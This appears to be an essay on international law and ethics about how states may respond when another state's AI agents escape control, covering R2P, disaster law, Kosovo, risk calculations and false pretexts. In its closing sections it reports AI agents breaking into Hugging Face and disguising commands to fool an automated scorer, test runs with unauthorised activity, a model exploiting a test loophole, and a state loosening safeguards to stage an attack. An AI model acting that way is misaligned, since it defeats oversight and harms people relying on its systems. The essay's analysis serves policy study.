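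Even proof of a crime would not be enough to justify force. Evans also requires that the Council approve it and that it be a last resort, proportionate and likely to do more good than harm. He doubted that dropping supplies from helicopters would have worked in Myanmar without a relief operation on the ground, and thought it could have started a war. Force might be more effective against an AI, because B would have to switch off one building instead of feeding people across a delta. But A's army might still fight back, and if flipping one switch would end the disaster, a neutral engineer could probably do it without soldiers.

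### Libya

The Council became less willing to authorise force for this purpose after the 2011 intervention in Libya. That March, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on the rebel-held city of Benghazi, and he had threatened to show the rebels no mercy. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The air campaign, which NATO soon took over, stopped the advance on Benghazi but lasted seven months, while the rebels conquered the rest of the country. They killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

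Russia, China and several other states accused NATO of using a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow a government. NATO's members replied that civilians were in danger for as long as Gaddafi's forces could attack them. That reply has some merit, since the resolution did not say when the campaign had to end. But the same reasoning would justify continuing almost any such operation until the government falls. When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, the Russian ambassador referred explicitly to Libya.

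Support for R2P had never been secure. In 2009 Evans reported that some states already regretted their 2005 vote. The Stanley Foundation, an American institute that held a conference on the United Nations in June 2008, found wariness of R2P in many parts of the world, although many developing countries embraced it, including some where atrocities had recently occurred. States did not abandon R2P after Libya. In 2021 the General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to discuss it every year, and the United Nations' *Key documents on the Responsibility to Protect* lists a 2025 report marking R2P's twentieth anniversary. But since 2011 the Council has not authorised another campaign like the one in Libya against a functioning government.

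A would have reason to fear that a mandate to protect civilians from its AI could be used to remove its ministers. B would be more likely to get a resolution through the Council if the text named the data centre, listed the permitted measures and set an expiry date.

### The later law on disasters

While states argued about R2P, the International Law Commission was drafting rules on disaster relief that apply even if no one has committed a crime, and it completed 18 draft articles in 2016. The text reproduced by the American Branch of the International Law Association (2023) defines a disaster as a calamitous event or series of events that causes widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage, thereby seriously disrupting the functioning of society. The preamble mentions both natural and human-made disasters. A national blackout caused by AI agents would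 therefore count, but forty deaths in a few hospitals might not disrupt society seriously enough.

The state where the disaster takes place (the "affected state") has the primary role in directing relief. Under Article 11, it must seek outside help if the disaster manifestly exceeds its own capacity. Article 13 requires its consent to any outside help but bars it from withholding consent arbitrarily. According to the ILC's commentary, a refusal is not arbitrary if the state is able and willing to respond adequately by itself, or has accepted enough help from elsewhere. If it has no other source of help and the offer follows the articles, there is a strong inference that its refusal is arbitrary.

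The articles give nobody a right to enter after an arbitrary refusal. If they became binding, such a refusal would breach international law, and other states could protest, claim reparation or perhaps take countermeasures, but they could not send troops.

The articles may soon become a treaty. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly decided in December 2024 to conclude one by the end of 2027. It later scheduled a conference for 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if necessary. The conference will no longer take place in Manila, and the United Nations said in its notice of the change that it was still considering a new location. A preparatory committee met from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Geneva Solutions' *codifying disaster response* (2026) reported at the time that some states still disagreed about how the treaty should handle sovereignty and human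 rights. According to a United Nations list, the United States sent its submission only after that meeting.

China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would remove most of the pressure on a government that refuses help. China wants to delete the ban on arbitrary refusal and make the duty to seek help optional by changing the wording to "may seek". The affected state would also decide whether the disaster exceeded its capacity. China argues that the ban is vague, that it lacks support in treaties and state practice outside armed conflict, and that other states could use it to interfere.

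China overstates the vagueness when it claims the commentary provides no criteria, because the commentary explains when a refusal is not arbitrary. Its worry about interference is more reasonable, since the articles do not say who judges a refusal. China cites similar doubts from many other governments. Malaysia and Ireland asked who would decide, and the United Kingdom thought arbitrariness would be hard to establish. It is therefore doubtful whether the ban on arbitrary refusals will survive in its present form. Losing it would matter for AI in particular, because China, home to some of the leading laboratories, would be free to refuse help without giving a reason.

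Another Chinese amendment would exclude armed conflict, and situations related to it, from the definition of a disaster. The ILC's text gives priority to the law of armed conflict but otherwise continues to apply during a war. Under China's version, if B bombed A's data centre during a blackout, A might no longer have a duty under the treaty to accept relief for its people.

### When A's own people are dying

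Suppose the agents black out A's own cities, thousands of people die without medicine or clean water, and A's government refuses all foreign help. The deaths alone do not trigger R2P under the 2005 text; A's reason for refusing also matters. If its ministers honestly expect their engineers to restore the power within a day, they may be making a terrible mistake, but they are not committing a crime against humanity. Evans's argument is stronger if they know they cannot restore the power and still refuse suitable help to protect the laboratory's secrets, because then they know people will die. A prosecutor would still have to prove they were pursuing a policy of attacking civilians.

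R2P would apply most clearly if a government restored electricity to loyal regions but deliberately withheld it from a rebellious province. It would then apply much as it does to a siege, whatever caused the blackout.

The disaster articles would apply in many more cases. A would be the affected state, and once it clearly could not cope, refusing all outside help would probably be arbitrary. It could still turn down B's engineers if it accepted a capable team from a neutral country. Article 8 lists relief personnel and technical resources among the forms of help, which should cover engineers who can stop the agents as well as people delivering generators.

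B should offer these two kinds of help separately. A may have defensible reasons to keep B's engineers away from the laboratory's technology, but it would find it much harder to justify refusing generators and medicine.

### When only foreigners are at risk

At stages 2 and 3, A's people are safe and the danger is to people in B. R2P was designed for a different case, in which people's own government attacks or abandons them and nobody else has a clear right to protect them. Paragraph 138 refers to a state's duty to protect "its populations", which would include foreigners living in A but not patients in B's hospitals. Those patients have a government that wants to protect them and has its own legal grounds for acting, although those grounds have gaps that R2P does not fill.

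The disaster articles fit this case badly too. People are dying in B, so B is the affected state and must not arbitrarily refuse help, while A is only a possible helper. If A turns away B's inspectors, it is not refusing relief for its own people. The definition of a disaster is loose enough for B to argue that this one "takes place" in A because the agents run there, but the articles exist to meet the essential needs of the people a disaster affects, and those people are in B.

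Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister who had launched the 2001 commission, and Allan Rock, a former Canadian ambassador to the United Nations, suggested applying the ideas behind R2P to other global problems, such as climate change. As Evans summarises their principles, the state concerned should respond first, other states should support it, and its failure or refusal to act should not settle the matter when the problem is a global priority. These principles would suit an escaped AI. Few governments would object to A trying to stop the agents and B offering engineers. The difficulty comes if A refuses the help, because someone must then decide what to do, and B will want to decide for itself if the Security Council is deadlocked.

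Evans objected that applying R2P's language to other problems would weaken it as a rallying cry against atrocities. That is a good reason for B not to use the term, but it doesn't count against a separate rule on AI. States could agree that a government whose escaped AI is killing people abroad must admit a team from neutral countries, whether or not the government is at fault. Such a rule would protect foreigners directly, and invoking it would not require accusing A of a crime.

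## Can an unlawful intervention be legitimate?

At stage 3, B may conclude that no legal ground permits an air strike and still want to bomb the data centre. It would then have to argue that the strike is legitimate although unlawful. The usual precedent for this argument is NATO's war over Kosovo.

### Kosovo

In 1998 and early 1999, Yugoslav and Serbian forces fighting Albanian rebels in Kosovo, then a Serbian province, drove hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes. After peace talks failed, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, starting on 24 March 1999. It did not ask the Security Council for permission, because it expected Russia and China to refuse. On 26 March, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian draft resolution condemning the bombing.

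*The Kosovo Report* (2000), by an independent commission initiated by Sweden's prime minister, concluded that NATO's campaign was illegal but legitimate. The Council had not approved it, but the commission judged that diplomacy had been exhausted and that the campaign had freed most of Kosovo's population from a long period of oppression. Justifying the campaign by this liberation relies on hindsight. Yugoslav forces expelled more than 800,000 people while NATO was bombing, and the commission accepted that the bombing had made this easier. B would have to defend its decision before it knew the outcome.

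The answer depends on what "legitimate" means. *The uses and abuses of legitimacy in international law* (Thomas, 2014) distinguishes legal, moral and social legitimacy. An act has moral legitimacy if it is right, and social legitimacy if people accept it as right. After the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, President Emmanuel Macron said that they lacked a legal framework but that there was "a legitimacy" in neutralising Iran's nuclear sites (International Bar Association, *Airstrikes on Iran*). His approval gave the strikes some social legitimacy but did not make them right.

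### What such verdicts do to the law

The main objection to the Kosovo verdict is that other states can use it. Duck of Minerva's *Iran and the shadow of the Kosovo intervention* (2026) describes a professor who argued in the 2000s that liberals could not consistently support the Kosovo war and oppose the invasion of Iraq, since both were fought without the Council's approval and justified on humanitarian grounds. Chesterman's *Legality Versus Legitimacy* (2002) found that the Kosovo debate suggested a view of international law as one policy justification among others. If governments see the law that way, they will set it aside whenever they have a better argument.

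NATO's members did not openly defend breaking the law. A committee of the British parliament later called the campaign illegal but "moral". In *Kosovo*, the barrister Mark Littman points out that this contradicted ministers, who had insisted that the campaign was lawful. Because they defended it as lawful, ministers claimed no right to ignore the Charter, though some would see their position as hypocritical.

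The argument came up again with the war on Iran in 2026. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with the norms but had to "be weighed against the principle of reality". Shany and Cohen, writing in Just Security, suggest that such reactions revive the reasoning behind Kosovo, the strikes on Syria over chemical weapons and the West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone. In each case, they argue, other governments found it easier to overlook the breach because the regime under attack was unjust. That pattern weakens B's case, because A's government has not massacred anyone and may be doing its best.

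B might prefer to invoke a "right of self-preservation", which Shany and Cohen also discuss. In the nineteenth century, this right let a state put its own survival above its legal obligations. Shany and Cohen warn that any state could abuse it. It also might not apply to B, because forty deaths, or even a much larger attack, would not necessarily threaten B's existence.

In *When is an illegal war morally defensible?*, Evans (2026) accepts that illegal force can sometimes be defensible, as it was in Kosovo, but says the Iran war lacked credible motives and a plausible path to a better outcome. The reply to Shany and Cohen in Just Security goes further and denies that the war was principled law-breaking. It argues that the United States and Israel sought no vote in the Security Council or the General Assembly, and proposed no new rule that they would accept if others applied it to them.

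B could pass that test by presenting its evidence to the Council, turning to the General Assembly if a permanent member used its veto, and publicly accepting that the same rule would apply to its own laboratories.

### Five criteria and a review afterwards

A state also needs some way to decide whether a breach would be justified. In 2004 the high-level panel that reported to the United Nations (2004) proposed five "basic criteria of legitimacy" for the use of force. For B's strike, they raise these questions:

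- Seriousness of threat: Is the expected harm clear and serious enough to justify force?
- Proper purpose: Is B's primary purpose to stop the agents, whatever else it might gain?
- Last resort: Has B explored every non-military option, and does it have reasonable grounds to think they would fail?
- Proportional means: Is the strike the minimum necessary in scale, duration and intensity?
- Balance of consequences: Does it have a reasonable chance of success, and is acting unlikely to be worse than not acting?

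B might satisfy all five criteria if its evidence is good, A has rejected even neutral engineers, a remote shutdown has failed and the building is empty. But the panel meant the criteria to guide the Security Council, not to replace it. It wanted force to be both legal and legitimate, and hoped that agreed criteria would make states less likely to bypass the Council. B can fairly use them to test its plan, since a strike that fails them has little claim to legitimacy, but meeting them would not give B the authority to strike.

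For preventive action, the panel also wanted credible evidence of a threat, taking into account both capability and "specific intent". The agents may have nothing that counts as intent, but plans in their logs would be a reasonable substitute.

An article from the Hoover Institution criticises the panel for treating real disagreements as problems of language and ignoring states' incentives. The criticism is partly fair, because A and B would each answer the five questions in their own favour, and a government would face no penalty for answering dishonestly.

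Buchanan and Keohane (2004) argue in *The Preventive Use of Force* that force against a threat that is not yet imminent can be justified only within an institution that holds states accountable before and after they act. A state that wants to strike would have to present its case to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. If the review found its claims unfounded, the state would face sanctions. States that had wrongly opposed a justified strike would also be held accountable. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democracies could consider the case instead.

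The review would be the more useful half of this scheme at stage 3, because B has only days to make its case. It would give B another reason to preserve the agents' logs, which it might need to prove that it was right. No such institution exists, but B could promise in advance to open its intelligence to independent experts and to pay if they found against it.

In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), Steven Lee disputes the claim that preventive force may sometimes be justified. Lee argues that a preventive strike remains morally problematic even after a fair procedure, because the people it kills may not have harmed anyone and might never have done so. In *Preventive war a useful tool* (2005), Steinberg would keep preventive force for limited purposes, including stopping the spread of a deadly disease. A disease outbreak resembles an escaped AI more closely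 than a weapons programme does, since a disease has no hostile intentions and the people living near an outbreak are usually blameless.

### Harming people who did nothing wrong

Most defences of killing in war start from the idea that an aggressor has lost the right not to be attacked. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), calls such a person "liable". He argues that people can be liable without being to blame, as long as they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat. One of his examples is a careful driver whose well-maintained car veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks that if either the driver or the pedestrian has to die, it should be the driver, who chose to do something that carries a small risk to others.

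The laboratory's managers resemble the driver, and after the incidents of 2026 they could not claim that the risk of an escape was unforeseeable. Seth Lazar, one of McMahan's critics, objects that such slight responsibility is not enough to determine who may be killed. His objection is persuasive for a junior technician but less so for an executive who ignored warnings.

Other people pose a threat without having chosen anything. Robert Nozick imagined someone throwing a man down a well. The man will crush the person at the bottom unless that person destroys him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that the person at the bottom may kill him, because the falling man would otherwise violate that person's right not to be killed. McMahan and Michael Otsuka reply that the man is no more responsible for his fall than a bystander would be, so killing him is no easier to justify than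 killing a bystander. Jonathan Quong also defends the killing, but he argues that it is permissible because people may give special weight to their own lives.

This dispute is of limited help to B, because the threat comes from the agents and not from the people near the data centre. A guard at the gate is only in the way. Nozick called such people innocent shields and compared them to someone tied to the front of a tank. Even Thomson, who would allow the ray gun, does not allow people to save themselves by killing bystanders. A's citizens do not become liable by electing the government that licensed the laboratory. Few of them could have known what the laboratory was doing, and some probably voted against that government.

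B therefore has to argue that the strike is the lesser evil. On this argument, the guard keeps his rights, but B may override them to prevent a far greater harm. Most philosophers who accept such arguments want far more lives saved than lost, though they disagree on the ratio. They also accept deaths as a side effect more readily than deaths as a means to an end, so B could more easily defend killing the guard while destroying the servers than killing the laboratory's engineers to stop them from building another system.

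Smaller losses are easier to justify, because people have some duty to accept losses in order to save others. A's citizens could hardly complain about a week without online banking if it saved thousands of lives in B, but they could complain if the strike cut off a hospital. B would owe them compensation for any serious loss, whereas an aggressor could not demand any.

### A 1 per cent chance of ten million deaths

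The lesser-evil argument lends itself to calculation. Suppose that B's analysts see a 1 per cent chance that the agents will kill ten million people, which amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. If a strike would kill fifty people and end the danger, it would be the lesser evil by a wide margin, and would still be the lesser evil at any probability above 1 in 200,000. Few advanced AI laboratories could prove that their own risk is lower than that, and some laboratories that study dangerous viruses could not either, so B could justify bombing many of them by the same reasoning.

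There are good reasons to do the calculation anyway. Governments make similar ones when they decide how high to build a sea wall. A rule that ignored every danger below 50 per cent would let B disregard a 49 per cent chance of losing a city. B has to act or wait whether or not it puts a number on the danger, and without a number its assumptions will be harder for others to challenge.

Nobody knows the probability of an escape, and there is no record of past escapes from which to estimate it. If the true probability is 0.001 per cent, the expected deaths fall from 100,000 to 100. The calculation must also include the other possible effects of the laboratory's work. If the same research has a 1 per cent chance of producing a medicine that saves ten million lives, stopping it permanently would lose as many expected lives as it saves, even on the higher estimate of the risk.

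Even a fairly good warning system would make many mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 laboratories are on course for a disaster, and that B's system identifies 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the 990 harmless ones. It would flag 108 laboratories, of which 99 are harmless, so B would bomb eleven harmless laboratories for every dangerous one. At fifty deaths per strike, that is 600 deaths for each disaster averted. Even with this many errors, the calculation would still support the strikes, as long as the only harm it counts from them is to people near the buildings.

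The risk of war can outweigh the benefit of a strike. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, a strike with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one would cause 100,000 expected deaths, which cancels the whole benefit in the original example. A government that believed the AI might kill everyone would still favor the strike, as Yudkowsky does. The answer then depends mostly on how likely the AI is to cause a catastrophe and how likely the strike is to start a nuclear war. Both probabilities are small, and nobody can measure them.

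Several governments may also be making the calculation at once. When any one of them can act alone, the one that most overestimates the danger decides for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If ten states each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to strike, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly decides to strike is about 40 per cent. This is a strong reason to require B to persuade other governments first, even if its own analysts are excellent.

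Such calculations should be able to rule out a strike, but not to justify one on their own. B should also need specific evidence about these agents, such as working attack code and a target. That evidence would put the probability far above 1 per cent, so B's case would no longer depend on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous number.

### Changing the rule or reducing the penalty

If some breaches are justified, states could write an exception into the law. A state could then save lives without breaking the law, and everyone would know the conditions in advance. But an exception for dangerous AI would be open to every state, including those that would use it as a pretext. It would also need wide agreement, and after Kosovo there was little agreement on an exception for humanitarian intervention. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected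 the "so-called right of humanitarian intervention". According to the reply in Just Security, only a tiny minority of states, most prominently the United Kingdom, claim a right to use force against atrocities without the approval of the Security Council or a regional organisation.

The alternative is to keep the ban and treat the lawbreaker leniently. The international lawyer Jure Vidmar distinguishes justifications, such as self-defence, from excuses, which leave the act wrongful but reduce the state's responsibility for it. He thinks humanitarian intervention, and perhaps even anticipatory self-defence, could be excuses. Excused force does not count as state practice supporting a new rule, so other states could forgive B without permitting the next state to do the same.

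Thomas Franck, in *Recourse to Force* (2002), compared this approach to an English murder case from 1884. After their yacht sank, two starving sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. The court held that necessity was no defence to murder and sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. The International Court of Justice treated Britain similarly in the *Corfu Channel* case. After the explosions, the British navy had swept Albanian waters for mines without Albania's consent. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, but decided that saying so was sufficient satisfaction and ordered no payment.

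The sailors had a court to judge them and a government to show mercy, but B may have neither. Few states accept the International Court's jurisdiction over their uses of force, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any penalty. Strong states would then be excused because nobody can punish them, while a weak state that acted for better reasons might face sanctions. An independent review like the one Buchanan and Keohane propose would reduce this unfairness, but only if strong states agreed to it before they needed it.

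Keeping the rule is still the better choice for AI. An exception would have to be loose enough to cover dangers that nobody can yet describe, and many states could invoke it against their rivals. Accepting a penalty also tests whether B believes its own warnings. If B really expects the agents to kill thousands of people, it should be willing to pay to rebuild a data centre in order to stop them. A government that would strike only if it bore no responsibility afterwards is probably less sure of the danger than it claims.

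## How could a false claim of lost control serve as a pretext for aggression?

A pretext is a stated reason for acting that hides the real one. In the example so far, B's stated reason is its real one, since its patients died and it wants to stop the agents. But a government that wanted to take A's chips, seize some of its territory or replace its ministers could give the same reason.

A state that claims another has lost control of its AI may be inventing the facts, exaggerating real ones, or sincerely mistaken. A sincere error is not a pretext, although a strike based on one does just as much damage. A true claim can also be a pretext if the state has another purpose. In *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, Pattison writes that a humanitarian intervention was "not obviously implausible" because Iran's government had brutally suppressed an uprising in late December 2025. But he argues that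 the war that followed had even weaker humanitarian grounds than the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Outsiders therefore have to check the motive as well as the facts.

### Mukden and Gleiwitz

On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden (now Shenyang) in north-eastern China, without telling the government in Tokyo. It damaged a short stretch of track. Japan's army blamed Chinese soldiers, and its evidence was the broken track and the word of its own men. The army took the city by the next morning and went on to occupy Manchuria.

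Much of the Japanese public believed the army. The League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which reached Mukden seven months later and reported in October 1932. It rejected Japan's claim of self-defence but did not accuse the army of staging the explosion, and said the officers on the spot might have thought they were defending themselves. The full story came out only after the Second World War. B's ministers could likewise repeat a false claim in good faith if their own intelligence service had planted the evidence.

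On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a German citizen with Polish sympathies, as evidence of a Polish raid. The SS staged several other incidents that night. The next day Hitler told the Reichstag that Germany was returning Polish fire. German newspapers reported the raid as genuine, but Britain and France were not persuaded and declared war two days later. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, confessed in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trial in 1945.

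Before invading Poland in 1939, Hitler told his generals that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war and that it did not matter whether the reason was credible. A pretext can work without convincing the victim's allies, as long as it gives the attacker's supporters a justification to repeat.

### Iraq's weapons

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On 5 February, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented satellite photographs, recordings of intercepted conversations and drawings of mobile biological laboratories to the Security Council. The drawings were based largely on the account of an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

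Most Americans believed the claims. Many foreign intelligence services also thought that Iraq had kept some weapons, though France, Germany and Russia wanted inspections to continue. The International Atomic Energy Agency discredited part of the case before the war, when it told the Council on 7 March that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The rest was not refuted until the autumn of 2004, when the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

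The Iraq case fits more than one category. The informant Curveball invented facts, officials left out their analysts' doubts, and many of the analysts sincerely believed that the weapons existed. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in May 2003 that officials had settled on the weapons as the main reason for war because everyone could agree on it. That suggests officials had other reasons too, though they may still have believed the weapons existed.

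### Russia's claims in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it accused the Ukrainian government of committing genocide in the eastern Donbas region since 2014 (Ukrinform, *ICJ continues public hearings on Ukraine’s genocide claims against Russia*). Russia could point to a real war there, which had killed more than 3,000 civilians on both sides of the front line. But the United Nations' count of civilian deaths had fallen to 25 in 2021, and genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. Few governments accepted the claim. On 2 March, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn the invasion, and only four others joined Russia in voting against.

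Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice two days after Russia invaded. In March 2022 the Court said it had seen no evidence for Russia's accusation that Ukraine had committed genocide, and ordered Russia to suspend its military operation. Russia did not comply. Ukraine had also asked the Court to find that Russia had breached the Genocide Convention by using a false accusation as a pretext for war. On 2 February 2024 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over that claim, because even an accusation made in bad faith would not in itself breach the Convention. It allowed only Ukraine's request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide to proceed.

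On 5 December 2025 the Court also admitted eight Russian counter-claims, by eleven votes to four. They allege that Ukraine committed and incited genocide and failed to prevent or punish it (Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2026, *ICJ’s Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*). Admitting a counter-claim does not prejudge whether it is true, although the Russian state agency TASS presented the order as recognition of the "validity of Moscow's arguments". But Donets and colleagues have good reason to call the result asymmetric. Ukraine, which complained of a false accusation, now has to defend itself against that accusation, while its complaint about the pretext is no longer before the Court. The Court gave Ukraine until 7 December 2026 to respond and Russia until 7 December 2027, according to Ukrinform's *Genocide case*, so a final judgment is unlikely before 2028.

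In March 2022, after the invasion had begun, Russia made a second claim, that Ukrainian laboratories with American funding were developing biological weapons. It published documents about dangerous pathogens that the laboratories had kept. The laboratories and the funding were real but part of an openly acknowledged public health programme. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council on 11 March that the United Nations knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. China nevertheless repeated Russia's questions. In November, Russia proposed that the Council investigate. Only China voted with it, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

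If state B falsely accused state A of losing control of an AI, A would be in an even worse legal position than Ukraine was when Russia falsely accused it of genocide. Ukraine could at least sue under the Genocide Convention, but there is no general treaty on loss of control for A to invoke.

### Why a claim about AI would be harder to refute

B could make a false claim without staging an explosion, because its evidence would be server logs, fragments of code and intelligence reports, most of which it could refuse to publish in order to protect its sources. Companies also withhold evidence of this kind. In November 2025 Anthropic reported with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to attack technology firms and government agencies. The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025) points out that the company did not reveal how it had traced the attack to China.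 Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders had little means of checking.

Logs can also be false even if no government forged them. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports on an investigation into OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators reviewed, the agents had made it appear that they were running one command while running another. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Still, if A publishes its laboratory's logs to prove its innocence, B can reply that the laboratory's agents could have falsified them.

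People are also likely to assume the worst about a rival. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit EleutherAI, said people would have called the break-in cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*.

There is no agreed threshold for "loss of control", so a state can easily exaggerate an incident. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. That July, the British government's AI Security Institute had found unauthorised but harmless activity in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately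 switched off some safeguards, so these figures are weak evidence of how ordinary products behave. But a hostile government could leave that out and report that a foreign laboratory's agents had escaped human control in one test out of twelve.

An accuser could find similar material about China. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports an American firm's claim that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment. China's safety framework of September 2026 warns that AI's self-accelerating development could exceed human control. The accuser could quote both accurately, even though neither shows that anyone in China has lost control of an AI. Beijing already dismisses some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. If governments come to regard every warning as a pretext, they may also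 ignore a true one.

A would then have to prove that it had not lost control of its AI. Iraq had similar trouble proving that it had no banned weapons, because it had destroyed weapons secretly in 1991 and could not document all of the destruction afterwards. Copies of an AI are harder to rule out than chemical shells, because they might be on any of thousands of machines, and an empty disk does not show where its files went. To prove that it was in control, A might have to open its most valuable laboratory to the state that was threatening it. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl warns that the transparency needed to build confidence could expose a state to spying or attack. A might therefore refuse out of caution and still look guilty.

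### A deliberate attack disguised as an accident

A could also falsely claim lost control to disguise its own attack. If A's intelligence service wanted to black out B's hospitals, it could have a friendly laboratory loosen its AI agents' safeguards, leave a route open from the test environment to B's grid, and express regret afterwards. If other states believed that private agents had escaped by accident, they would not treat the attack as A's act, and B would have no right of self-defence on most readings of Article 51.

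Disputes within countries show how useful this excuse might be. American legal experts told the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, because the agents acted autonomously and there was no evidence that anyone had designed them to break into other networks. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports ethicists' warnings that companies may avoid accountability by blaming "rogue" algorithms. The excuse should weaken with repetition, though. The law professor Ryan Calo says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that an incident was foreseeable now that such incidents have begun to happen.

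States have disguised cyberattacks before. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world, locking computers and demanding a ransom. It looked like ordinary crime, but researchers soon noticed that the attackers could not restore the files of victims who paid. In 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

A claim that damage was accidental can be hard to disprove even when everyone knows what caused it. In October 2023 a Chinese-owned ship, the *Newnew Polar Bear*, broke a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia with its anchor. The anchor, found on the seabed, proved which ship was responsible but not whether its captain intended the damage. Chinese investigators blamed a storm, but Estonian officials doubted that a crew could drag an anchor so far without noticing.

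In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may have little time or information to distinguish a technical failure from an attack. She adds that governments have the authority to manage a crisis, but much of the relevant expertise is in companies and universities. She told Channel 4 News in September 2026 that the uncertainty was "really terrifying". Zilan Qian, of the think tank GovAI, told the same programme that the United States and China need a channel for convincing each other that an AI acted autonomously.

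Other proposals came from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for officials to say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. He also wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", since otherwise both countries could claim to have it while giving their machines very different amounts of freedom. Neither government has formally adopted these recommendations. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the notification system the two governments discussed that month would also cover actions by autonomous systems that the other side might mistake for an attack.

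These experts worry mainly about honest misunderstandings, which a hotline would help with. But a government can also lie over a hotline. Sun Chenghao, who responds to Sisson in the same publication, comes closer to a solution. He wants crisis channels to include technical means of distinguishing genuine failures from deliberate hostile acts.

The time needed to identify the attacker would still be a problem, because a state planning a disguised attack might need only a week. In a RAND wargame summarised in the newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025), a cyberattack crippled American infrastructure and killed dozens of people. The suspects ranged from China to terrorists to a rogue AI, and the intelligence agencies took a week to settle on the AI.

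If state A says its AI agents escaped, state B should ask A to shut them down at once, preserve the logs, admit neutral engineers and offer compensation. These requests can limit the damage from a false claim by making it harder to sustain. An honest government has good reason to do most of this anyway, while a dishonest one would have to give up its weapon or explain why it wants an uncontrolled AI to keep running.

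### The argument from abuse

Goodman (2006) recounts in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* that lawyers have argued about pretexts for as long as they have argued about humanitarian intervention. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended wars to protect another ruler's subjects. He conceded that greedy states would misuse the idea, but argued that a right does not disappear because wicked people abuse it. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel objected in 1758 that Grotius's view "furnishes ambition with numberless pretexts".

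The modern version of Vattel's objection also applies to a new exception for escaped AI. Governments that want a war look for a legal justification, and the exception would give them another. In most cases no court could test their claim before the attack began. Powerful states would use the exception against weaker ones far more often than the reverse, so the harm from false claims could exceed the benefit of the few honest interventions. Thomas Franck and Nigel Rodley made this argument about humanitarian intervention in 1973, after India intervened in what became Bangladesh. Britain's Foreign Office agreed in 1986 that "the scope for abusing such a right argues strongly against its creation".

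Japan claimed self-defence after Mukden and Germany did so after Gleiwitz, but nobody proposes to abolish that right because aggressors have misused it. An opponent of a new exception therefore has to show that it would lead to wars that the existing excuses would not. An exception for lost control of AI seems likely to do so. An aggressor claiming self-defence normally has to accuse its victim of an attack, but it could claim lost control even against a peaceful government that had broken no rule, as long as the country had an advanced AI laboratory.

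### Does having to give a reason restrain governments?

Goodman, an American law professor, thinks that legalising humanitarian intervention could discourage rather than encourage wars with hidden motives, because a public justification also affects the government that gives it. Leaders who spend months telling voters that they want to save civilians may start to believe it, or find that the public will not support anything else. He draws on the political scientist Jack Snyder's studies of "blowback", in which leaders become trapped by their own propaganda.

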